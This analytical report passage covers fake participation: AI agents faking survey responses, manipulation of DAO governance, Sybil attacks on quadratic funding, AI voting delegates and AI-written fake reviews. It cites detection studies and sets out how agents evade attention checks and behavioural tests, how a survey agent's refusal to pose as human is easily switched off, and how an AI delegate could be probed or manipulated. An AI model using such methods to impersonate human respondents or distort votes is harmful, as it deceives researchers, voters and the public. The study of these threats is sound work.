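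Survey companies use attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood tested the agent on 20 of these checks, using 300 personas for each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Westwood also instructed humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution.

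Westwood made the agent favour a party by adding one instruction. In a question about the 2028 presidential election, 38.3% of the personas chose the Republican without the instruction, compared with 97.3% or 1% with it, depending on the party named. The personas still reported roughly the same party affiliations, so a pollster checking the sample's partisan balance would have seen nothing wrong.

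Each completed survey cost about $0.05, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

These results are strong evidence that a model can choose plausible answers, but weaker evidence that it can remain in a working panel. To save time, Westwood generated the experiments' answers without the interface program and showed the whole process only in an example. The 99.8% figure therefore does not measure whether the simulated typing and mouse movements would pass as human. The agent also did not have to open an account, receive an invitation or build up a history.

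### How few fakes change the leader

Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll, and 510 prefer Smith while 490 prefer Jones. If an operator adds 21 fake respondents who all choose Jones, Jones leads by 511 to 510. The fakes are 21 of the 1,021 respondents, or about 2%. In general, d + 1 fakes are enough to reverse a lead of d respondents.

Those 21 fakes raise Jones's share by only one point, from 49% to just over 50%. The margin of sampling error in a poll of 1,000 is about three points, so a careful reader would call the race a tie with or without them. Raising Jones's share by five points, to 54%, takes 109 fakes, because (490 + 109)/(1,000 + 109) is 54%, and those fakes would make up almost a tenth of the enlarged sample.

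Westwood repeated the exercise for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate led, at a cost of $0.50 to $2.60 per poll. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. Westwood seems to have used the margin for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as wide, so a lead larger than that margin would take more fake respondents.

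Averaging several polls only partly protects against fake respondents. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people in which an operator added fewer than 30 fake respondents to each of five polls. Thirty fakes shift the gap in one poll by about two points, and adding that many to five polls shifts the ten-poll average by about one point, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

The price of five cents does not include the cost of accounts. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has about 102,000 active members in the United States. If a poll drew 1,599 genuine respondents at random from a panel of that size, an operator would need about 640 accounts to expect 10 fakes among the answers, and about 3,300 to expect 52. The operator would need fewer accounts if its agents accepted every invitation or claimed to belong to a group underrepresented in the panel. If the pollster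 gave respondents from that group a weight of three, seven fakes would count as much as 21 unweighted ones. Even so, the cost of obtaining and keeping accounts probably matters much more than the cost of the answers.

### What researchers have found in real panels

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's paper conflates three things: a person asking a chatbot for help, an agent completing a survey from a link, and an agent remaining undetected in a managed panel. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, while the paper's alarming conclusions depend on the third. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is only partly right, because Westwood published the analysis code but not the scripts that submit answers.

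Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues. The study found that under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were probably not human, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the figure was 16% of 400 responses. The flagged responses were of poor quality, whereas AI agents given the same survey scored higher than humans on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon therefore thinks that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood replied that nobody outside Prolific can check its detection tool. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, so it provides little evidence about newer or less trusted accounts.

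In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published a more independent test, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. Agents often failed five of the tests, and people rarely did. The best of these five checked for typing that was unnaturally fast or evenly paced. Others set tasks too hard for most people, or hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Zhang and colleagues then counted how many respondents on seven platforms failed at least one of the five.

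| Source of respondents | Number tested | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 41.0% |

People who paste in an answer or look something up can also fail, so these percentages don't measure the share of agents. The difference between Prolific and the people tested in person was not statistically significant. But the gap between 6% and 41% is far too large to be due to chance, so a researcher's choice of platform matters a great deal.

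Human respondents who consult a chatbot are a separate problem, and estimates of how many do so range from 0% to 35%. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to records of 712,930 survey submissions, rather than relying on detectors or self-reports. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, a rate that did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026, but 68% of them had used it at least once. This may explain much of the disagreement between studies, since asking people whether they have ever used AI will produce a much higher figure than counting the answers it affected.

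The 1% could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues could not see. They also found that the researchers running the studies had approved and paid for all 60 submissions in which a worker visibly ignored a ban on AI. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for written responses does not examine.

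In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded that the unusual response times they had reported on Prolific did not establish that bots were present. They still think such studies are vulnerable to AI agents.

### How long the checks last

Westwood's agent passed the standard attention checks of 2025. A year later, five tests chosen by Zhang and colleagues detected every agent that worked alone, provided its designer had not seen the tests. The detected agents included some running an improved version of Westwood's prompt. The tests were less reliable when a person helped the agent. OpenAI's Atlas browser agent escaped detection in a third of its human-assisted runs.

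One designer, who had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, used Claude Code to build an agent that four of the five tests never caught. The designer did not try to beat the fifth, Google's bot filter reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was too slow and expensive to make money.

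That should reassure a researcher worried about people who fake responses for pay, but it is not much comfort to a pollster worried about propaganda, because an operator who wants a headline does not need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, the 52 fakes in Westwood's hardest case would cost $324, plus the accounts. Not knowing the tests stopped the other designers, so panels have good reason to change their tests often and keep them secret.

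Checking the text alone is an unreliable way to detect AI respondents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors easily recognise simple chatbot answers but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Behavioural traces improved detection, especially in combination, but an operator could remove any single trace with the right prompt. In Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), many browser agents admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Westwood's experiment shows that this behaviour is easy to switch off.

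### Fakes that want money

Most survey fraud is done for money, and much of it is done by people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Leib Litman's research, which found groups that trade advice on getting into surveys and sell each other Mechanical Turk accounts. Many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English. CloudResearch cites an estimate that 30–40% of online responses are fraudulent or unusable, though it sells fraud protection and so benefits from a high figure.

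These respondents do not care about the result, but they can still bias it. Many answer "yes" to everything, since "yes" often qualifies them for more surveys. If 1% of the public holds an extreme belief and 5% of respondents say "yes" regardless, the survey will report that almost 6% hold it. For an opinion that half the public shares, the same respondents would raise the result only to 52.5%. This is why opt-in polls can measure presidential approval fairly well and still produce absurd findings about rare views. A 2023 poll for *The Economist* reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, which was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024).

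Fraud distorts survey results most for groups that are hard to recruit, because fraudsters claim to belong to them, hoping for more survey invitations. In Britain, a YouGov survey for the Bible Society appeared to show that monthly church attendance had risen from 8% to 12%, especially among young people. YouGov later apologised after finding enough fraudulent respondents to change the result by a few points. It blamed poorly applied fraud controls and did not mention AI.

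Accidental bias can even make a poll look more accurate. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents just after the 2024 presidential election. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, close to the real result. When Mercer removed the 18% who failed trap questions, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station, Harris led by three points. With an automated screening service, her lead was six points. The bogus respondents had leaned heavily towards Trump, which hid a bias towards Harris among the genuine ones. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, bogus respondents had favoured Joe Biden, so they were probably just naming the winner each time.

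Mercer also tried keeping only respondents whose names and addresses matched a voter file, but this made the data slightly worse. About half of the respondents refused to give their details, and most of those who refused were genuine. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter.

Westwood's language-model agent never claimed to have visited the moon, so Mercer's trap questions would probably not have caught it. Paid survey answers might therefore become more plausible as agents replace careless humans, and the errors in them would then depend on how the model portrays an American of a given age and party.

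### Fakes that want a result

An agent bloc that always gives the same answer needs far fewer responses to distort a poll, because none of them cancel out. If 6% of a sample is fake and splits evenly between two candidates, the gap between them barely changes, but if all 6% choose the trailing candidate, a five-point lead disappears.

The clearest example of such a bloc appeared in the British health department's open consultation in 2023 on restricting disposable vapes. The department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as bots, according to a *Tobacco Control* study summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). All but two of these answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. The department discarded the bot responses, and the ban went ahead. If it had counted them, opponents would have outnumbered supporters by about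 three to one even if every genuine respondent had backed the restrictions.

The researchers could not verify the department's classification or identify the sender. *The Guardian* called the bots AI, but they wrote no text, and a simple script could have ticked the same three boxes 90,000 times. The responses were also easy to remove because they were so uniform. An operator using personas like Westwood's could have varied the other answers and added written comments.

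There are no known comparable cases in managed panels. This is only modest evidence that none exist, because the studies of panels looked for signs of AI, not for groups of accounts pushing the same answer.

### Which surveys the threat reaches

Westwood called the threat "potential" and "existential". "Existential" is fair for open web polls, though the vape consultation suggests that they were already unsafe without capable agents. It is also fair for marketplaces with weak vetting, where a researcher may be unable to tell how many answers came from people.

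Measured rates of AI respondents in well-run opt-in panels are low at present, and an operator would have to maintain hundreds or thousands of accounts to influence one national poll. But the low rates mainly show that few people yet use agents to earn money from surveys, and a determined campaign might still succeed. The easiest targets are probably small polls on local or obscure questions, where a few dozen fake responses can change the result and there is no second poll to compare it with.

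AI agents largely cannot enter probability samples, because researchers select participants by lot. Westwood recommends returning to recruitment by address where accuracy matters most, and asks panel companies to disclose how they verify members and limit their activity. Recruiting by post is expensive, so many academic studies and quick polls will keep using volunteers. Citizens' assemblies also select people by lot, so they have the same protection but are also expensive.

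None of these designs helps if the pollster is lying, and inventing a poll is easier than infiltrating one. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) recounts how a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October 2026 that it had no real data behind most of its releases. *The New York Times* and others had included the firm's numbers in their polling averages during the midterm campaign. Wedgewood admitted this only after a rival aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, had examined raw data that the firm had sent it.

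## Voting power in decentralised autonomous organisations

Polls and comment dockets are meant to count people, so an operator can distort them with false identities. Most DAOs count tokens instead, so false identities add no votes. But anyone can buy voting power by buying tokens, and the price can be surprisingly low.

### From proposal to automatic execution

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process for making a decision. An eligible member posts a proposal, members discuss it on a public forum, and token holders then vote, often on a website outside the blockchain. The proposal passes if it attracts enough votes (the quorum) and a large enough share of them are in favour. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, then carries out the decision automatically, for example by paying a grant. The contract does this for any vote that meets its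 rules, even a suspicious one, whereas an agency can disregard suspicious public comments.

Tokens change hands constantly, so many DAOs count votes from a snapshot, a record of how many tokens each account held at one moment. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, reports that Compound, a lending service, took its snapshot about 44 hours after someone submitted a proposal and made successful proposals wait another 48 hours before execution.

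Token holders who do not want to vote can delegate their votes to someone else while keeping their tokens. Delegation is meant to counter apathy, but apathy remains common. *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation* (Droll, Kaushik and Messias) cites earlier research in which only 1% of users voted frequently. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites an analysis of more than 370 proposals at Compound and the token exchange Uniswap, in which three to five voters could decide most votes.

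### Beanstalk: borrowed votes

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a digital currency intended to stay worth one dollar. On April 17, 2022, an attacker took control of Beanstalk with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, so lenders can safely lend strangers very large sums without collateral.

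CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes how an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's assets, then waited the 24 hours that the emergency procedure required. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion in stablecoins and exchanged it for assets that carried voting power in Beanstalk. This gave the attacker more than 78% of the vote, above the two-thirds needed to execute a proposal immediately. The contract paid out, and the attacker repaid the loan from the proceeds and kept about $76 million. CertiK puts Beanstalk's total loss at about $182 million. Fortune (2022) reported that Beanstalk's developers offered to let the attacker keep 10% of the money as a reward for returning the rest.

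Beanstalk's leaders admitted that they "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of the vote, according to The Paypers. Stephens explains in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that Beanstalk measured voting power at the moment of the vote rather than at a fixed earlier point. With a snapshot from the day before, the borrowed money would have bought no votes. The 24-hour wait was also misplaced, because it ended before the vote and left no time to react to the result.

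### Compound: accumulated votes

A snapshot does not stop someone who buys tokens before it is taken and keeps them. In May 2024, a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound to put 92,000 of its COMP tokens into goldCOMP, an investment product the group had designed. Other members disliked the idea because the Golden Boys would control the money. According to alextnetto.eth and colleagues, a security adviser had also noticed that 325,000 COMP, only 75,000 short of Compound's quorum, had moved from the exchange Bybit to new delegates in a similar pattern.

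The group tried again on July 15 and lost by 578,660 votes to 118,530, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). alextnetto.eth and colleagues suspect that this attempt was bait to reveal how many votes the opponents had. Nine days later, the group submitted Proposal 289, which asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, as The Block reported in *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Support had grown by more than 560,000 votes since the previous attempt, while opposition had grown by about 55,000. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

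Low turnout reduces the price of a takeover. At about $48 per token, the winning votes were worth roughly $33 million, and the two sides together cast only about 13% of the roughly 10 million COMP in total. With full turnout, a majority would have required more than 5 million tokens, worth over $240 million even if such a large purchase had not raised the price. The real cost was also well below $33 million, because the buyers still owned their tokens after the vote. They risked a fall in the price, and COMP fell by nearly 7% in the day after the proposal passed.

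Members disagreed about whether this was an attack. The security adviser, Michael Lewellen, thought it could count as one if the group persisted against the wishes of all the other delegates. Humpy replied that the arrangement did not permit stealing. Ogle, whom Humpy had named as a co-signatory for the group's funds, denied having known about the vote. In a post on X that The Block quoted, Ogle called the group "self-serving but good actors". Nobody needed to fake an identity, though splitting the tokens among several accounts may have made the accumulation harder to spot.

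The payment would also have raised the bloc's voting power from about 6% to 11% of all COMP, because the Golden Boys could choose who voted with tokens deposited in goldCOMP. An hour after Proposal 289 passed, an opponent submitted a counter-proposal to give a group chosen by the community control over the execution of proposals. The opponent timed it so that its snapshot would fall a few hours before the Golden Boys could vote with the new tokens. The two sides reached a truce within two days, and Tally lists Proposal 289 as cancelled.

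The Beanstalk attacker relied on a flaw in the voting rules and a very large loan, and Humpy's group relied on capital and patience. Neither takeover needed AI, and AI agents without tokens would have added no votes to either.

An attacker can rent votes from willing token owners instead of buying tokens. In April 2025, one user paid 5 ether (about $10,000 in the Ethereum blockchain's currency) to control $6.5 million worth of votes in an election at Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. The election was for a committee seat paying nearly $100,000 over a year, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The rent was about 0.15% of the tokens' value. A snapshot does not prevent this, because the owners held the tokens when the DAO recorded them.

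### Systems that reward headcount

Some organisations use quadratic voting to limit the power of wealthy members. Each voter has a budget of credits, and casting v votes costs v² credits, so the second vote adds three credits to the total and the tenth adds nineteen. A member with a hundred times as many credits as another can therefore cast only ten times as many votes.

Quadratic voting works only if each person has one account. Someone who divides a budget of C credits equally among k accounts can buy √(C/k) votes with each, for a total of k × √(C/k) = √(kC). With 100 credits, one account gets 10 votes, but twenty-five accounts with 4 credits each get 50 votes in total. If the organisers give every new account its own 100 credits, the twenty-five accounts would have 250 votes.

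Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. A sponsor provides a pool of matching money, and the formula favours projects with many donors over projects with a few rich ones. To find a project's total funding, the organisers take the square root of each donation, add the roots and square the sum. A single $100 donation gives (√100)² = $100, so the match is zero. If the donor instead splits the $100 into $4 donations from 25 fake accounts, the total is (25 × √4)² = $2,500, of which $2,400 is matching money. Organisers scale the matches down if the pool is too small, but splitting the donation still gets the project a larger share of the pool.

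| Accounts sharing 100 tokens, credits or dollars | Token votes | Quadratic votes | Matching money before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | $0 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | $300 |
| 25 | 100 | 50 | $2,400 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | $9,900 |

Gitcoin uses quadratic funding to support open-source software, and its *Defending Quadratic Funding In Grants Round 10 And Beyond* (2022) states that the mechanism "is under Sybil attack". The attackers' costs are mainly transaction fees and decoy donations to legitimate projects, which make their accounts look normal. An attack is profitable if it brings in more matching money than it costs. In its seventh funding round, Gitcoin adopted a cheaper way of processing transactions, which helped honest donors but also removed much of the attackers' cost. Gitcoin concluded that it had to make each identity more expensive to obtain.

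Gitcoin also changed the formula. The matching money in quadratic funding can be written as a sum over pairs of donors. In the example above, twenty-five accounts make 300 pairs, and each pair brings in $8, for a total of $2,400. The pairwise version pays less for a pair of donors the more their donations overlap, because accounts that keep supporting the same projects may be working together. According to the discussion thread *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Gitcoin used this version for the official results of Round 7, and its data scientist Frank Chen recalculated the round without it to see the difference. That comparison measures how much money the formula shifts between projects, but not how many donors were fake, because the formula also reduces matching for friends who sincerely like the same software.

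By 2024, Gitcoin's defences included Passport, which asks donors to collect evidence of identity such as social media accounts and past transactions, as Gitcoin's *Sybil Resistance in Quadratic Funding* describes. Organisers also look for suspicious accounts after a round closes. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis* explains that some of these accounts' owners are not trying to help any particular project. They "spray" small donations around, perhaps hoping for an airdrop (free tokens that a project gives to past users) or trying to make a bot's account look human. They distort the result even though they don't care what it is, as do survey fraudsters who want only the payment.

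AI agents are more useful to an attacker in quadratic funding than in a token vote. A script can already divide $100 among a hundred accounts, but an agent could also give each account a plausible history and choose different decoy donations for it. That would make suspicious accounts harder to find and the pairwise formula less effective.

### AI delegates at work

An AI delegate reads proposals and votes on behalf of token holders. In one of the best-documented trials, Arbitrum's DAO lent 7 million ARB tokens in September 2024 to a voting pool run by a project called Event Horizon, for a term of one year. Anyone who passed a Passport check could help decide how the pool voted, regardless of their own holdings. The pool counted members equally, so a few fake ones could have steered the votes of tokens worth about $3.5 million.

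Event Horizon predicted more than 2,600 voters, but a critic in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* counted an average of 16 per proposal, many of whom were already delegates. Event Horizon then gave each user an AI agent that voted according to preferences the user expressed in a short conversation. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose from about 10 to 150, according to Event Horizon's *The mission*.

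The switch came after someone used fake accounts to manipulate the pool. Event Horizon responded by tracking internet addresses, blocking services that hide them and comparing the conversations users had with their agents. It conceded that it could not be certain each agent represented a different person. Some of the increase in voters may therefore have come from people with several agents.

L2BEAT, an organisation that votes as a delegate at Arbitrum, asked the DAO to reconsider the loan. It pointed out that the pool had become the DAO's 19th largest delegate and that members had never approved the change to AI voting. In mid-2025, members voted to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, which returned 6.9 million to the treasury (*[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*). Several members who supported the cut wanted the experiment to continue at a size that could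 not swing close votes.

On Polkadot, another blockchain network, a developer called Karim built a delegate named Cybergov, which votes with tokens that the Web3 Foundation assigned to it. Three language models evaluate each proposal, one focusing on Polkadot's growth, one on its finances and one on its security. Karim explains in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* that Cybergov votes yes or no only if at least two of the models agree, and otherwise abstains. It publishes the material behind each vote so that outsiders can detect tampering. *Cybergov V0* argues that three models that are each right more than half the time should do better together, but this assumes that they make different mistakes.

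DeGov Agent votes automatically before deadlines, and its developers list the DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service as a user, according to the forum post *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal AI "stewards" that would learn from a user's past actions and vote on the user's behalf. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* acknowledges that low turnout is a problem, but argues for making it safer for people to vote themselves instead.

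### How closely an agent matched human votes

Capponi and colleagues tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. For each proposal, the system gathered the text, forum comments, voting records and market data, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, chose an option. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time. Human voters who had voted at least five times matched it 76.6% of the time on average.

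Most of these votes were easy to predict, because on average 94% of the voting power backed the winning option. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had no more than 60%, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. It did better on yes-or-no proposals (58.1%) than on those with more options (42.1%). Removing the discussion and the running tally made little difference, and the agent still matched 91.7% of all results.

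Even a perfect score would not show that the agent could represent any individual holder. Capponi and colleagues instructed it to maximise the organisation's long-term growth and gave it no individual holder's preferences. A holder who usually disagrees with the majority wants a delegate that votes with the losing side. The study also compared the agent's choices with market movements, but this adds little evidence. On the most common kind of proposal, a yes-or-no vote on a change, the token's price rose after 46% of the decisions the agent supported and 46% of those the DAOs made.

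### Could agents cure low turnout?

*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) argues that agents would eliminate low participation by alerting holders to relevant proposals or voting on their behalf, even during the summer holidays. The best support for this idea is Compound's Proposal 289, which won by fewer than 49,000 votes and would have failed if agents with another 0.5% of all COMP had voted against it. Higher turnout makes a takeover more expensive, whether the extra voters are people or software.

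However, agents would have helped only if they had opposed the proposal. Its text called goldCOMP an "exciting investment opportunity" and described various safeguards, while the case against it depended on who controlled the money and who had been buying tokens. *Cybergov V0* admits that its current system judges whether a proposal looks good more than whether its backers can deliver. An agent with that weakness might have voted for Proposal 289. Many of the largest COMP holders are exchanges and investment firms that don't vote, partly from apathy but also for legal or security reasons that more convenient voting would not remove.

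The Arbitrum trial shows that agents can raise the number of votes cast, but whether that counts as greater participation depends on what participation is meant to achieve. Event Horizon argues that a thousand agents with 95% accuracy would represent people better than ten humans voting for themselves, because it makes no difference who casts the vote. The critic in the forum thread replied that the DAO had wanted to empower people with something to say, not to collect instructions from uninterested people.

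Event Horizon's argument is reasonable if agents are 95% accurate and their errors don't favour one side. Suppose 520 of the thousand users favour a proposal and 480 oppose it. If agents on both sides err 5% of the time, the proposal should still pass by about 518 to 482. But if all fifty errors turn a supporter's vote into a "no", it fails by 530 to 470. Event Horizon gave the 95% figure only as an illustration, and proposed to check accuracy partly by seeing whether people kept using their agents. That is a poor test because an agent keeps voting until its user intervenes, so continued use may mean that the user is satisfied or has forgotten about it.

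After the incident with fake accounts, Event Horizon also offered to abstain from contentious votes that its pool was likely to decide. This would have protected Arbitrum from manipulation of the pool, but the pool's members would have had no say in the votes where they could make a difference.

### Many holders, one delegate

If the holders of 7% of all COMP gave their votes to the same AI delegate, that delegate would have about 700,000 votes, more than either side cast on Proposal 289. A single misjudgement could then decide where $24 million went. Turnout would look much healthier, although all the additional votes would come from one decision.

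Karim publishes Cybergov's code and instructions so that anyone can check its votes, but a dishonest proposer could use them to run a private copy and test one draft after another until the models approve. A popular human delegate can hold as much power as Cybergov but cannot be copied and tested in this way. A proposal might also contain text written to manipulate the models. Karim listed such manipulation as a risk when applying to run the system, and had not yet decided how to handle it.

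Giving each holder a separate agent reduces the danger if the agents follow different preferences. Event Horizon's pool provides some evidence that they can. In an election that ended on December 3, 2025, the pool split its 385 votes among six candidates, and the most popular received 39.5%, according to Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025). In another vote, on lowering a quorum, Goverland shows 199 in favour and 20 against. Those members were not all following one instruction, though separate agents that run on the same model may still share its mistakes.

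*Toward Web 4.0* reports that no DAO currently limits the share of votes that AI delegates control. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because the blockchain records which address voted, not whether a person or a program made the choice. Capping every delegate, human or AI, would avoid this problem, but an operator could register ten delegates, run the same software behind all of them and keep each under the cap. The cap would therefore give operators a reason to create false identities again.

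## Fake reviews and ratings

Star ratings are also open counts. An operator who tries to sway a DAO gains only if a particular vote goes the right way, whereas a seller with an inflated rating may profit every day from customers who trust it.

### How reviews become sales

A star rating is usually some form of average. If a product has 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, ten fake five-star reviews raise its rating to 4.0. In general, raising the average of n reviews from a to b takes n(b − a)/(5 − b) five-star fakes. This number is proportional to n, so a product with 2,000 reviews would need 1,000 fakes for the same rise. Lowering a good rating takes fewer fakes. Four one-star reviews would lower a product with 20 reviews from 4.0 to 3.5.

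A product's rating affects sales in two ways. Shoppers take it as a sign of quality, and a shop's ranking algorithm probably uses it, along with the number of reviews, to order search results. A higher position brings more sales, which bring more reviews. A new product has the most to gain, because there is little other information about it for shoppers or the algorithm to use.

### The paid review market on Amazon

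*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) is based on direct observation of sellers buying fake reviews, whereas most researchers have had to guess which reviews were fake. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants went into private Facebook groups and identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers there. The groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review" and averaged about 16,000 members.

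A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then received a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the recruit also received a commission, which averaged $6.24. To make the purchase look natural, sellers asked recruits to search for the product instead of following a link, and to wait ten days before posting. Few of the products were brand new or badly rated. Half already had at least 45 reviews, and the products' average rating was 4.4, slightly higher than their competitors'.

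After recruitment began, the average rating in each week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Sales rose most for products that had been on Amazon for less than four months and had eight or fewer reviews. The average rating of these products did not rise, probably because most started with five stars, so the fake reviews must have helped them mainly by raising their review counts.

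These figures do not measure how many sales the reviews caused, because the recruits' own purchases count as sales and many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. However, in mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and 74 products whose sellers recruited reviewers around then gained almost no reviews from the recruiting. Their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of the other products improved by about 16%. Recruits presumably bought products in both groups, so their purchases cannot easily explain the gap. This is fairly good evidence that fake reviews increase sales. However, 74 products is a small comparison group, and the deletions coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns, which affected demand for some products much more than others.

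Within eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting, the average rating in new reviews fell from 4.4 to 4.1, lower than before the campaigns, and sales dropped. Among products less than 60 days old when recruitment began, more than 20% of new ratings were one star two months after it ended. Genuine customers should have kept the ratings high if sellers usually bought fake reviews to advertise good products, a possible motive some economists had suggested.

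UCLA Anderson Review describes later research in which sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average, while honest sellers lost sales. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (2025) considers the further harm that shoppers who suspect fakes may trust all ratings less, including accurate ones.

Fake reviews are still bought and sold. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who openly seek paid reviews on Facebook, and specialised websites that supply reviews from people or bots.

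### Reviews written by AI

Recruits in the Facebook groups wrote their reviews for no extra charge, so a language model would have saved those sellers very little. AI is more useful to a supplier who posts many reviews without buying anything. In September 2026, Singapore's consumer regulator said that one provider had sold fake review services to about 100 businesses, using AI-generated reviews and paid reviewers recruited on Telegram (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026). In a 2024 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that subscribers to Rytr, an AI writing tool, had produced hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for garage door repair companies and other businesses (ABC News, *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*).

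Estimates of how common AI-written reviews are depend on detectors. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products through Pangram, the detector that the Technology Policy Institute used on FCC comments. Pangram flagged 909 (3%) as AI-generated. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the rest. Spero runs the company that sells Pangram, and the sample covered only best-sellers, although a few fake reviews could help less popular products more. The extra five-star ratings might come from sellers, or from satisfied customers who used AI because they could not think of much to say.

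In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses, without using detectors. They compared the week before each new OpenAI model or price cut with the week after. They reasoned that if cheaper or better AI produces fake reviews, the change should appear mainly in unverified reviews, which Trustpilot has not linked to a confirmed transaction or experience.

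Unverified ratings fell by an average of 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, or about one review in 300. Verified reviews did not change noticeably. New models accounted for most of the effect, and price cuts for little. Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that firms use AI to attack their rivals, although Trustpilot's filters may just catch more of the fake praise.

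The timing suggests that AI affected the reviews, but the evidence that rivals wrote them is weak. Angry customers who found it easy to write complaints with a new chatbot would produce the same pattern. Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do, but found no significant change in similarity. Their method also cannot show what share of all reviews AI wrote.

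Readers struggle to tell AI-written reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues showed 288 people in Britain 50 reviews, half from Amazon and half written by OpenAI's o1 model, which was told to include slang and typos. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Seven leading chatbots of early 2025 did no better, scoring between 36% and 50%. Specially trained detectors may do better, but the study did not test any.

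People were most suspicious of glowing reviews, so fake negative reviews fooled them more often. A firm that wanted to hurt a competitor would benefit from this, and it would also need fewer fake reviews to move the average than a firm promoting itself.

### Polished and invented reviews

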